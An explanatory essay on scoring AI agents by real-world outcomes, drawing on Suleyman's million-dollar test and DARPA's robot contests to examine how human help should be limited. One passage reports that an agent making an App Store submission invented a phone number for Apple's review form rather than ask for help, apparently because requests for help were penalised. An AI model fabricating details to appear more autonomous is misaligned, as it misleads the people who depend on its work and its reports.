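# Designing Real-World Challenges That Measure How Autonomous AI Agents Are

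## What an outcome challenge is and why people want one for AI agents

An outcome challenge is a test that scores an AI system by what it achieves in the world, instead of by its answers to set questions. The organiser, who writes the rules and judges the entries, names a goal such as earning a profit, publishing an app or driving a vehicle to the end of a course. The operator, the person or team that enters a system, sets it up and lets it run, and the result decides the score. Engineers held contests of this kind for vehicles and robots long before chatbots existed. Since 2023, interest has spread to AI agents, which can send email, write software and spend money. Several groups have given such agents real money and told them to make more.

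The result is hard to interpret because people choose an agent's tools, write its instructions, open its accounts and sometimes step in when it gets stuck. If a company announces that its agent earned a million dollars, somebody has to find out how much those people contributed.

### Agents and scaffolds

Researchers do not agree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and finds that it persists among companies that sell agents. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes a language model directing its own process and choosing its own tools. A product that stops every ten minutes to ask permission could meet Anthropic's definition but would not fit OpenAI's "independently" well. A working definition that covers the systems in outcome challenges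 is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, email or a bank account.

A language model on its own only produces output such as text. Other software must turn that text into a click or a payment, report back what happened, keep notes and prompt the model to carry on. This software, together with the instructions and tools that people supply, is called the scaffold. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give a well-documented example in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. They tested whether an agent could build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They ran Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw and gave it a virtual Mac with accounts at Apple, Gmail and GitHub (a site for storing code). Setup took about eight person-hours, and they did two dry runs to find faults before the real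 run.

So humans do some work for every agent before it starts. Eight hours of creating accounts seems harmless, but an operator could also write a detailed business plan into the instructions, and that would be a large part of the job. A count of interventions (human acts during a run that change what the agent does or do part of its work) would not include the plan, because it was written before the run.

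### How it differs from a benchmark

Most AI testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, often hundreds, that a program can grade. Anyone can run the same tasks on a new model and compare the scores.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that these scores can be too high or too low. They may overstate an agent's ability because a task specified precisely enough to mark automatically can also be trained for, and because test questions leak into training data. They may understate it because an agent that could do a job may fail when a website shows a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors) or limits how many requests it accepts. Some tasks are also too expensive to repeat several hundred times for a leaderboard. For example, a project in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, cost about $20,000.

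An outcome challenge spends its budget on one or a few long runs. No answer key can leak, because nobody knows beforehand which product will sell. The agent has to deal with CAPTCHAs, slow suppliers and suspicious customers as part of the task. But the organiser gives up most of what makes benchmark scores comparable. A handful of runs cannot rank models, because markets change from week to week and, as Kapoor and colleagues warn, two runs of the same agent may differ by more than two different agents do.

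Their own method, open-world evaluation, overlaps with the outcome challenge. They also set a long task in a live setting, but they judge it mainly by reading the agent's logs, and they let people remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. A pure outcome challenge is scored only on the result. This makes it much easier to explain to the public, but it also means that a person could have done the work without changing the score.

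Benchmarks mostly avoid the problem of human help, because no one can help an agent through several hundred tasks. But a person can help during a single run that lasts for weeks, and has to when a bank asks for identity papers.

Kapoor and colleagues want outcome challenges to give early warning. Many agents may soon do cheaply what one agent can do today with a large budget and some luck, and institutions need time to prepare. AI companies that set risk thresholds also need a way to tell when a model has crossed them. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, point out that companies' safety frameworks use the ability to complete certain long tasks alone as a threshold for higher risk, and one of their examples is an AI that generates its own revenue.

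### Suleyman's million-dollar test

A widely reported proposal came from Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and in 2023 ran a start-up called Inflection AI. It grew out of his complaint about the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In that test, a machine counts as intelligent if a judge exchanging typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. Chatbots could already more or less pass. *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (Shin, 2023) reports Suleyman's objection that passing revealed nothing about what a system could do or understand, or whether it could plan.

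His replacement appeared in his book *The Coming Wave* and in an essay that July for *MIT Technology Review*. *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed giving an AI $100,000, a few months and one instruction: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform". To succeed, the AI would have to find and design a product, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate the contracts and run the marketing. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could already sketch a strategy and write the advertisements. Suleyman wanted to test whether a system could join many such goals together "with minimal oversight". He thought AI still lacked the ability to break a large goal into smaller ones and work through them, a dependable memory, and access to current data on things like components. He thought success could be as little as two years away.

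Hackaday's *The Turing test is dead long live the Turing test* (2023) remarked that most humans would fail the proposed test too, and so would not count as intelligent. This is a fair objection to the name but a weaker one to the test itself, since Suleyman wrote that he was not asking whether the machine was intelligent "as such", only whether it could make a meaningful impact in the world. Still, the remark suggests that the proposal needs a baseline, such as how often a competent person with $100,000 would manage the same thing.

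To Suleyman, a pass would show that AI could take over much of the activity of a business, leaving a small team of human managers to oversee and double-check. He called this stage "artificial capable intelligence" and placed it between the AI of 2023 and artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that matches people in every area. He wrote that giving agents real tasks raised urgent security and ethical problems, and that there should be a conversation, and "likely, a pause", before anyone deployed such a system.

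In January 2026 Suleyman, by then head of Microsoft AI, restated the test on X. Telecomlive's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman has a 'test' for Sam Altman* quotes the new wording: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Agarwal (2026) reported it on 6 January in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*. Suleyman usefully added the word "legally", but he dropped the retail platform and the deadline. An agent could now try to pass by buying shares and waiting twenty years, or by putting the whole sum on a long-odds bet.

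Loose wording makes it easier to claim that an AI has passed a challenge. Suleyman gave a similar version, a tenfold return on $100,000, in an interview with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who then argued in Metatrends' *Turn $100K into $1M autonomously* that an AI had already done it. His example was Truth Terminal, an agent that the researcher Andy Ayrey released on X in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in Bitcoin, it promoted a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT, and the value of its wallet rose to more than $1 million. Truth Terminal arguably meets the tenfold-return wording, but it falls far short of the 2023 wording because it designed no product, dealt with no manufacturer and sold nothing on a retail platform. Diamandis does not say what part Ayrey played in running the account or who controlled the wallet.

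### How much help is too much

None of these versions answers that question. The 2023 essay comes closest, and it allows quite a lot of human involvement. A human would still "approve various points", open the bank account and sign the contracts, while "the work would all be done by an AI".

Opening a bank account is a formality, since anyone with the right papers could do it and it adds nothing to the business. Approval is harder to classify. If the agent proposes twenty products and the human rejects nineteen, the human has picked the product, even though they only approved or refused proposals. Signing is hard to classify for the same reason, because a person who sends a contract back over a clause they dislike is negotiating.

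Feng and colleagues sort agents into five levels by the role left to the user. At the fourth level, the user is an "approver", who acts only when the agent cannot proceed alone, for instance because it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action. At the fifth, the user is an "observer", who can only watch the agent and switch it off. Suleyman's test, as he worded it, is for the fourth level.

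Feng and colleagues give a reason to think the difference sometimes doesn't matter. One agent might earn revenue alone while another fails only because nobody is there to approve a step. A safety framework might rate the first as more dangerous, but if a single click would have let the second succeed, the two carry similar risks. This is a good argument against disqualifying an entry because a person gave a trivial approval. But the approver in their scheme also helps when the agent reaches a failure state it cannot get out of, and rescuing the business may be the hardest task in the run. An "approvals only" rule would therefore do little to define what help is allowed. The organiser would have to specify which decisions people may take and have a record of the ones they took.

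In March 2023, the writer Jackson Fall told GPT-4 to act as an entrepreneur called HustleGPT with a budget of $100, according to ACS, the Australian Computer Society. The model told Fall to buy a web domain and set up a site earning commission on eco-friendly products. Fall did most of the labour, measured in hours, while GPT-4 made most of the decisions. An organiser who wants to limit "human help" therefore has to choose whether to limit human labour or human decisions.

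### Capability, autonomy and reliability

"An agent made $1 million" can be read as a claim about capability (the job got done), autonomy (no person did the hard parts), or reliability (it would happen again).

The App Store experiment shows how widely results on capability, autonomy and reliability can differ. The agent spent about 45 minutes building and submitting an app, and Apple published it ten days later, so the agent and its helpers could complete the task together. On autonomy, Kapoor and colleagues report five interventions. Apple's rules or a crash in the scaffold caused four of them, and the fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it had already received. They acknowledge that counting the crash as nobody's fault was a judgement call. The experiment provides almost no evidence about reliability because it included only one full run.

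The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent they would judge it on avoidable human help, and they suspect this encouraged it to invent the number. If so, a challenge that penalises every request for help may lead agents to make things up.

Capability and autonomy can vary independently. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which the developer designed an agent to work without its user. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every action. A program that can only use a calculator, on the other hand, may run unsupervised all day. When judging a challenge, what happened during the run matters more than the design, because people can step in to help an agent that its developer meant to run alone.

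Measuring an agent's reliability requires running it on the same task more than once. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes several measures, the simplest of which is outcome consistency. An agent attempts the same task several times, and its score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, the lowest possible score, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because the score measures consistency, not capability. With a single run, *p* is either 0 or 1, so the score is always 1 and gives no information about consistency.

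Greater capability also doesn't guarantee greater reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Checking reliability in Suleyman's test would be expensive because ten attempts need $1 million in starting capital. Attempts run at the same time in the same market may also interfere with each other.

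Which of the three matters depends on who is asking. An official worried about agents that raise money for criminals should probably take one success seriously, even if a human helped with a few clicks. A shop owner who is considering letting an agent run the shop needs all three.

### Prizes, and the position in December 2026

Suleyman offered no money for passing his test. When an organiser does, the challenge becomes an inducement prize, which is money promised in advance to whoever first or best meets a stated goal. For example, the hotelier Raymond Orteig offered $25,000 for the first non-stop flight between New York and Paris, and Charles Lindbergh won it in 1927. Unlike a research grant, which pays for a plan, or a Nobel Prize, which rewards work already done, an inducement prize pays only if someone achieves the stated result. Competitors choose the method and bear the cost of failing,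 which suits a sponsor who has no idea which method will work. A prize for AI agents also gives operators a reason to pass off human work as the agent's, a problem Orteig's prize did not have because it allowed human pilots.

Suleyman's two-year deadline passed in mid-2025, but at the end of 2026 agents doing business with the general public for real money were still struggling to make any profit, let alone a tenfold return. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses*, published in September 2026, seven leading models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours, and none took in any revenue. All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, whose results came out that December, lost money.

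## Defining success: the DARPA driving challenges

Whether Truth Terminal passed Suleyman's test depends on the wording. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, set a much clearer test for driverless vehicles. In its two desert races, the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, a vehicle had to drive itself to the end of a set course in under ten hours, which was easy to check.

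### The desert races of 2004 and 2005

By 2002, more than a decade of military research had produced only a few slow, clumsy prototypes of driverless vehicles, according to Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally*. DARPA then tried a public contest, offering $1 million to the fastest vehicle that finished within the time limit. On 13 March 2004, 15 vehicles attempted a 142-mile route through the Mojave Desert. The best of them, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered about 7 miles, according to DARPA's report to Congress on the prize (2006). One vehicle crashed into a fence, another went into reverse when it encountered sagebrush, and some never moved. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not award the prize.

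DARPA doubled the prize and held the race again on 8 October 2005, over a different route of 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's Stanley, a converted Volkswagen Touareg, won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. Sandstorm, one of two Carnegie Mellon entries, finished about 11 minutes later. All but one of the 23 starters got further than the best vehicle of 2004.

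Because the routes differed, 7 miles and 132 miles can't be compared directly. But the vehicles had improved a great deal. Princeton University's entry, which came nineteenth in 2005, later completed the whole 2004 course as well, according to Princeton PAVE's *2005 Grand Challenge*.

### How DARPA chose the finalists

For the 2005 challenge, 195 teams applied, but DARPA could put at most 25 vehicles on the route, partly because of its land-use permit, so it cut the field in stages.

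| Stage | Teams | What DARPA looked at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | 195 | Eligibility |
| Five-minute video | 136 | Whether the vehicle suited the desert and obeyed the rules, and whether its sensors and navigation worked |
| Site visit | 118 | Three runs on a 200-metre course with turns and obstacles, plus the team's management plan |
| Qualifying event (semi-final) | 43 | Repeated runs on a 2.5-mile course with a narrow gate, a steep hill, a vehicle to pass and a tunnel that blocked GPS |
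| Final | 23 | 132 miles of desert |
| Finished | 5 | |

DARPA wrote that the results of every stage correlated with performance in the final. It called the correlation "significant" for the videos and "high" for the qualifying event, but published no coefficients. The results of the leading vehicles are consistent with this claim. Carnegie Mellon's other entry, H1ghlander, earned the first starting position, with Stanley second and Sandstorm behind them, and the same three vehicles took the first three places. Further down the order, the qualifying runs predicted performance in the final less well. Mojavaton, for example, completed the qualifying course at the first attempt but covered only 23 miles of the final.

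These correlations also cover only the teams that DARPA let through. If the video stage had eliminated a vehicle that could have finished, the results would not show it. Princeton came close to being such a case. At its site visit in May 2005, its vehicle followed the GPS route but failed to avoid several trash cans, and DARPA did not select it. But DARPA kept Princeton and eight other teams as alternates and visited them again in August. Princeton's vehicle performed flawlessly on that visit and went on to start the final as tenth seed.

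The vehicle stopped after 9.6 miles. Its software never fully deleted obstacles it had already passed, so it was soon tracking thousands of them, and the computers could not keep up. The team later fixed the bug by changing one line of code in three places. A run of two or three miles was unlikely to expose a fault that builds up with distance. An organiser who admits business agents to a three-month challenge after a one-day trial would risk missing similar faults.

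### What the rules were for

Most of the rules ruled out some explanation of a good result other than the vehicle's own driving.

The ten-hour limit prevented vehicles from finishing by driving very slowly. DARPA wanted speeds useful to the military, about 15 to 20 mph, and covering 132 miles in ten hours requires an average of at least 13.2 mph. DARPA also made sure that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup could physically handle the course, and told the teams so. This removed most of the mechanical engineering from the contest, so when a vehicle failed, the most likely cause was its software or sensors, which were what DARPA wanted to test.

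The 2005 rules required "fully autonomous behavior and operation at all times" in both the qualifying event and the final. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules* (April 2003), an early version of the 2004 rules, shows what this meant in practice. Vehicles had to carry all their computing on board, and teams had to remove any remote controls before the start. The only signals that could be sent to a vehicle were the organiser's stop command and freely available signals such as GPS. A team member who touched the vehicle on the course would disqualify it. The winner also had to certify to the government that it had followed the rules. One clause in the rules allowed DARPA to exclude unwanted ways of winning.

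If no interventions are allowed, nobody has to decide which ones count, as Kapoor and colleagues had to in their App Store experiment. But a vehicle in the desert sometimes needs a person to stop it, and DARPA kept that job for itself. It fitted its own remote emergency stop to every vehicle, tracked all of them live and sent a crew to follow each one. This was mainly for safety, but it also meant that no team could claim to need a radio link to stop its vehicle. Designers of trials for AI agents could do the same.

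The 2003 rules then sorted stops by cause. DARPA credited the lost time if it stopped a vehicle for a reason that was not the vehicle's fault, but eliminated the team if it had to stop the vehicle from driving off a bridge. Such accounting can matter a lot. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) reports that DARPA paused the winning vehicle twice in the 2005 final, for a total of 9 minutes and 20 seconds, to keep it clear of H1ghlander. Stanley won by only about 11 minutes.

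DARPA's help also made the task easier. When Stanley caught up with H1ghlander, DARPA halted the slower vehicle so that Stanley could drive round it. Thrun and colleagues say that Stanley could not navigate in traffic. DARPA also stopped the fifth finisher, a 15-ton truck called TerraMax, at sunset, about 80 miles in, and let it resume the next morning. Somebody also added five gallons of diesel. DARPA still called this more than 24 hours of autonomous operation, with those exceptions stated. That seems fair, since neither the fuel nor the stop command helped the truck choose where to drive. TerraMax averaged 10.2 mph and took about 13 hours to drive the course, so it finished but missed the time limit.

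DARPA kept the route secret so that teams could not drive it beforehand, record every rock and have the vehicle replay the recording. It closed the general area to teams from 29 July 2005, more than two months before the race, and gave them the exact route only two hours before the start.

### Two hours with the route file

DARPA supplied the route as a computer file with 2,935 points, each with a latitude and longitude, the width of the permitted corridor and a speed limit. As Thrun and colleagues point out, no vehicle had to work out the overall route, so the challenge was mostly a test of finding the road and avoiding obstacles at speed.

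The autonomy rule covered only what happened on the course. Before the start, teams could edit the route file by hand however they liked. Many teams copied it to their vehicles unchanged, according to Scientific American. Carnegie Mellon's Red Team had 13 route editors, three speed setters, three managers, a statistician and a strategist waiting in a mobile office near the start.

Software first laid the route over a 1.8-terabyte database of satellite and aerial photographs, elevation models and laser scans, some of which the team had gathered by driving nearly 3,000 miles around the Mojave. It turned the corners into curves and calculated a safe speed for each. Then it cut the course into segments, and a manager assigned one to each editor. The editors adjusted the route so that the vehicle would take tight turns as a racing driver would and keep away from cliff edges. They marked gates,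 washouts and underpasses as slow, and paved roads and dry lake beds as fast. At least four people checked every part of the route.

The team's leader, William "Red" Whittaker, chose the finishing times. He wanted H1ghlander to take 6.3 hours and Sandstorm 7, and the software adjusted their planned speeds to match. Sandstorm finished a few minutes over its target, but H1ghlander took about an hour longer than planned. If H1ghlander had finished on schedule, it would have beaten Stanley by half an hour.

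*Preplanning for high performance autonomous traverse of desert terrain* (Gutierrez, Galatali and colleagues, 2005) explains that the Red Team did this because robots could not yet read the terrain and slow down for rough ground, as good human drivers do, without planning in advance. People therefore supplied some of the judgement that the vehicles lacked.

Stanford gave this job to a program. It smoothed the route, worked out how fast Stanley could safely take each turn and finished in about 20 seconds on a laptop. Stanley got no other information about the course. It drove slower than planned for nearly a third of the distance because of what it sensed on the way.

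Human judgement also went into Stanley. The team recorded a person driving over rough ground and used the recording to set how big a jolt should make Stanley slow down and how quickly it should speed up again. But the team did this before anybody knew the route, and the settings had to work on any desert road, whereas Carnegie Mellon's editors made decisions about particular cliffs and gates. The same distinction applies to an agent that runs a business. General advice on bookkeeping is part of building a scaffold, while a plan for the particular market, written after the organiser has announced the goal, is part of doing the task.

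It is hard to say how much the editing helped. The Red Team's own article, *A Robust Approach to High-Speed Navigation for Unrehearsed Desert Terrain*, credits human planning with making the system more reliable, but Stanley won without it. Even with an edited route, a vehicle still had to find the road itself. In Beer Bottle Pass, a narrow descent with a sheer drop on one side, DARPA's corridor matched the real road poorly. Stanley drove on average 66 centimetres to the right of the corridor's centre there, and Thrun and colleagues suspect that following the centre line would have been fatal in many places.

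### Five minutes' notice in 2007

DARPA's next race, the Urban Challenge, left almost no time for this kind of editing. It took place on 3 November 2007 on the streets of a former air force base in California. Vehicles had six hours to complete a 60-mile course, according to Newser's *Carnegie Mellon Wins $2M in Robot Car Race* (2007). They had to merge, park and cross junctions alongside each other and 30 cars driven by professionals.

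DARPA split the information into two files. The finalists received a map of the road network two days before the race. Each team received its mission, the order in which the vehicle had to visit certain checkpoints, only five minutes before launch. People could still study and annotate the roads by hand during those two days. But a large team of editors could hardly review a 60-mile route in five minutes, and the vehicle had to choose its own way between checkpoints.

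The qualifying event tested that choice. On one of its three courses, vehicles took turns at four-way stops and then met roadblocks that forced them to make a U-turn and plan a new route. Another course tested merging into two-way traffic, and a third tested lane-keeping and parking. DARPA narrowed 89 applicants to 35 semi-finalists and 11 finalists. Almost half of the finalists were out of the race by mid-morning, and six finished, a much larger share than in 2005.

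DARPA could no longer use its simple win condition for the harder task. A vehicle that ran every stop sign might have been quickest, so the result depended on driving conduct as well as time. Nuit Blanche's *Small summary of what DARPA's Urban Challenge entails* (2007) lists some of the criteria, including staying in lane, keeping a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead and giving way in the right order at junctions. Route Fifty's *CMU team takes charge at Urban Challenge* (2007) reports that about 150 officials judged the races using the California Driver Handbook. They spent the night after the race reviewing the data.

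Carnegie Mellon's vehicle, Boss, won the $2 million first prize, and Stanford's Junior came second. A spectator at the finishing line could not have known this, and DARPA's own accounts differ on which vehicle finished first. On an archived page, Junior crosses the line a minute before Boss, while on DARPA's later page Boss crosses 19 minutes before Junior. Officials also had to make decisions during the race, such as separating the Cornell and MIT vehicles after they bumped into each other and letting both carry on.

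### Three ways to define a win

The desert races set a fixed time limit of ten hours and offered a prize to the fastest finisher within it. An organiser could instead score each entry against a baseline, such as a human's performance on the same job.

A fixed threshold sets an absolute standard, so every team can fail, as happened in 2004. But a near miss and a hopeless attempt get the same score. On a strict pass-or-fail count, the vehicle that drove 7 miles did no better than the ones that stayed at the start, and DARPA could tell them apart only because it also recorded distance. Suleyman's test has the same problem, since an agent that turns $100,000 into $900,000 fails along with one that loses everything. A pass-or-fail result also leaves out cost. The 2005 result took no account of what each team had spent on its vehicle, and DARPA itself spent about $7.8 million running the event,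 excluding the prize.

Rewarding the fastest finisher ranks the entries that pass, but only relative to the other entrants. It can also give a lot of weight to small differences. Thrun and colleagues estimate that without its camera system Stanley would have needed about 7 hours and 5 minutes, which might have put it behind Sandstorm. Each vehicle ran only once, so nobody knows whether a second run would have produced the same order.

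The finishing time also does not show how close a vehicle came to failing. Stanley's laser data stalled 17 times in the early part of the race, and four of those times the vehicle swerved sharply to avoid obstacles that did not exist. Once it drove onto the bank beside the road, which happened to be drivable. The Stanford team had a better measure of reliability from its own testing, the average distance between failures serious enough that a human driver had to take over. A race that each vehicle runs once cannot produce such an average. The distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004 to 20 miles in July 2005, and the last 418 miles before the qualifying event were free of such failures.

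A baseline would have helped to interpret the winning time. A vehicle that kept exactly to the speeds DARPA had set would have finished the course in about six hours, and Stanley took roughly 15 per cent longer. A skilled driver in the same Touareg would have been a more demanding comparison, and a vehicle that blindly followed the GPS points would have been a much easier one. An entry can look good or bad depending on which baseline the organiser picks, and it could still beat any of them once by luck.

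An organiser can also choose a baseline that separates the vehicle's work from that of the people behind it. If Sandstorm had driven the same course several times with the raw route file and several times with the edited one, the organiser could have estimated the Red Team editors' contribution from the difference in results. The equivalent for an AI agent is to run it with and without the operator's business plan.

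## Limiting human help during a run: robot and cybersecurity contests

DARPA banned all human help on the course in its driving races. In later contests, it set jobs that no robot could yet do alone, such as cutting a hole in a wall or searching a cave, so it had to allow help but limit it. It gave teams time penalties for help, slowed the connection between people and robots, and capped the number of people who could take part. It banned help altogether in contests that ran entirely on computers.

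### Charging for rescues: the Robotics Challenge

DARPA started the Robotics Challenge after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident to develop robots for places too dangerous for people. At the finals in Pomona, California, on 5 and 6 June 2015, each of 23 teams had an hour per run to get its robot through eight tasks. According to *NimbRo Rescue* (Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues, 2018), the robot had to drive a vehicle to the disaster site, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in drywall, do a surprise task with its hands, cross rough terrain or debris, and climb stairs. One surprise task was to move an electrical plug from one socket to another.

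DARPA wanted "task-level autonomy" rather than full autonomy. A person would give a command such as "Open the door", and the robot would work out the movements. The opposite was teleoperation, in which a person directs each movement from a distance. DARPA hoped the robots in the finals would be about as competent as a two-year-old child.

Robots often fell or got stuck, and people could then go onto the course and reset them. According to Popular Science's *For Autonomous Robots, The School of Hard Knocks Is In Session*, each reset added 10 minutes, a sixth of the run, to the team's time. DARPA ranked teams by the number of tasks they completed and used time to separate teams with equal scores, so a team that reset its robot lost no points unless it then ran out of time.

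A team could also avoid every rescue and get no advantage in the ranking. ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports that WPI-CMU, the joint entry from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, was the only team to attempt all the tasks without a reset or a fall. It completed seven of the eight tasks each day and placed seventh, behind teams that completed all eight or completed seven in less time.

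Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who were members of that team, argue in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?* that the rescues mattered more than the ranking suggested, because a disaster robot is useless if people have to rescue it. Of the teams that attempted everything, they think only their own and Carnegie Mellon's other entry, CHIMP, might have survived both days in a real disaster. They had an obvious interest in this argument, but it is a good one because nobody can walk into a damaged reactor to pick up a robot. If the contest was supposed to represent those conditions, a ten-minute penalty was far too small.

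### Slowing the connection

The penalty applied only when someone touched the robot. Operators could control it remotely without penalty, but DARPA limited this by restricting the connection. The idea was that an operator who can barely see what the robot sees cannot direct every finger movement, so the robot has to do more by itself. The restriction was also realistic, because radiation shielding and power cuts had disrupted communication with the robots at Fukushima, according to Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge*.

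At the trials in December 2013, the connection alternated between good and bad minutes. *On The Effects of The Variations In Network Characteristics* (2023) reports that it carried 1 megabit per second with a delay of 50 milliseconds each way in good minutes, and 100 kilobits per second with a delay of 500 milliseconds each way in bad ones.

The finals were much stricter in one respect. Schwarz and colleagues report that operators could never send more than 9,600 bits per second to the robot, roughly the speed of an early 1990s modem. In the other direction, the limit depended on where the robot was:

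| Where the robot was | Data from robot to operators |
| --- | --- |
| Outside (driving, door, stairs) | 300 megabits per second |
| Inside the building, first 45 minutes | 9,600 bits per second, with one-second bursts at 300 megabits per second that became more frequent |
| Inside the building, after 45 minutes | No more blackouts |

So a slow team eventually got a good connection indoors, though it had by then used three-quarters of its hour.

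This restricted what the operators could see more than what they could do. Schwarz and colleagues, whose University of Bonn team entered a robot called Momaro, sent one camera picture per second over the slow channel, shrunk to 160 by 120 pixels, along with the robot's joint positions and a rough outline of nearby objects. Sharper pictures arrived in the bursts. Each command to move an arm needed 96 bits, and the operators sent up to five a second, or 480 bits per second, a twentieth of what DARPA allowed. One operator wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot's arms by moving their own hands. Crowe (2015), in *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge*, counts nine people who controlled Momaro during different tasks.

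The leading results were as follows.

| Team | Tasks completed | Time (min:sec) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KAIST | 8 | 44:28 |
| IHMC Robotics | 8 | 50:26 |
| Tartan Rescue (CHIMP) | 8 | 55:15 |
| NimbRo Rescue (Momaro) | 7 | 34:00 |
| RoboSimian | 7 | 47:59 |
| MIT | 7 | 50:25 |
| WPI-CMU | 7 | 56:06 |

KAIST, from South Korea, won $2 million. Four of the 23 teams scored nothing.

According to Popular Science, the MIT team tried to communicate with its robot as little as possible. Its operators could point at a lever and leave the robot to plan the rest. MIT and Momaro, which had nine controllers, each completed seven tasks, but MIT took 16 minutes longer. Momaro could roll on wheels while MIT's robot had to walk, so this is not a clean comparison of their control methods. Still, the standings did not show that MIT's robot had done much more of its own work than Momaro had.

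The slow connection did penalise some kinds of human help. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), from the IHMC group, explains that teams lost time if a person had to tell the robot where objects were, because this meant waiting through several blackouts. IHMC still came second, with what the paper calls "scrupulous direct teleoperation". Crowe describes the same entry more generously, as a sliding scale of autonomy on which a person took over when the robot was stuck. The IHMC group knows best what its operators did, but it has some reason to make its starting point look low, because the paper is about its progress since 2015.

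Faults in DARPA's network also affected the results. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost its connection for at least six minutes when the link should have been at full strength, and the clock kept running. The team's first run took almost the whole hour, so its official time of 56:06 must come from the second run. Without the lost six minutes, it would have finished just ahead of MIT. Atkeson and colleagues also blame themselves, because they could easily have programmed the robot to start some tasks on its own if the connection failed.

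### What the operators did

Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, watched the operators in the control rooms of the 20 teams that agreed to take part, while other observers watched the robots on the course. The researchers split each task into subtasks, recorded attempts, times and serious incidents, and compared these with the way each team controlled its robot. Teams tended to do better when they divided the work according to what the operator and the robot were each good at, and when they combined data from several sensors into displays that operators could view from different reference points. This is a correlation across 20 teams with very different robots, so the more successful teams may have been better at everything, including designing displays.

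Atkeson and colleagues describe the division of labour between operators and robots in more detail, using reports that teams volunteered about themselves. No robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous. In most teams a person located the object, for example by marking a valve in a camera image, and typically did nothing more if all went to plan. Many robots then refined the object's position and worked out its size from vision and laser data. The robots planned their own walking and kept their own balance, though operators could usually correct the footsteps.

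People had also done a lot of the thinking beforehand. The teams knew what kind of door handle, valve and vehicle to expect, and most robots had a single plan for each task. These plans failed easily, and KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the finals was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. DARPA's programme manager, Gill Pratt, called the robots "mostly just puppets". That is too harsh, because they balanced and walked by themselves, but it is fair in that they relied on people to understand the task.

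The operators also caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues had expected the robots to be the problem but concluded that the people were, although people were also responsible for much of the good performance. This complicates any rule that deducts points for help, because an intervention can itself lower the score, and a robot that did badly under a clumsy operator might have done better alone.

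### One supervisor: the Subterranean Challenge

In DARPA's next large robot contest, the Subterranean Challenge, teams sent groups of robots into tunnels, city underground structures and caves to search for objects such as backpacks, mobile phones and dummies representing survivors. DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021) set the rules for the final, held that September. The prize round was a single 60-minute run with 40 objects. A team earned a point for each object it correctly identified and located to within five metres. The rules capped each team at 45 reports, which limited guessing.

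Each team could have five people at the entrance to the course, with different rights:

- One human supervisor sat at the base station, the computers that linked the robots to DARPA's scoring system. Only this person could send the robots commands by radio, and see the maps and pictures they sent back.
- Up to four people formed the pit crew. They could launch and repair robots, change batteries and even modify software. They could see a robot's battery level or network status, but nothing about the course or the objects in it.

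The team could not replace the supervisor once the run had begun. Safety officers in the pit crew could stop a robot in an emergency, but if they stopped it inside the course, it had to stay inactive for the rest of the run. A robot could start again only if the supervisor had triggered the stop.

DARPA allowed only the supervisor to control robots remotely on the course, and did not expect teleoperation to be worthwhile. Rock and long passages would weaken the radio signal without DARPA having to interfere with it. The supervisor would also have to divide their time among several robots. In a 60-minute run with six robots, driving each by hand for an equal time would leave each one standing still for 50 minutes.

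The cap pushed teams to automate. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) describes how Team CoSTAR built a software "copilot" that scheduled jobs for the robots and the supervisor together, to reduce the supervisor's workload. Team Explorer also had one operator run a mixed group of robots.

But the supervisor could still do some of the most valuable work. The rules let this person study the robots' pictures and decide what to send to DARPA's scoring system. If a robot sent back a blurry picture of a red shape, the supervisor could decide that it was a backpack and worth one of the 45 reports. The score therefore measured the robots and one trained person together. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared the robots' performance with and without an operator in 16 half-hour missions adapted from the challenge. The robots found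 more objects and covered more ground with an operator, although the results were comparable under routine conditions.

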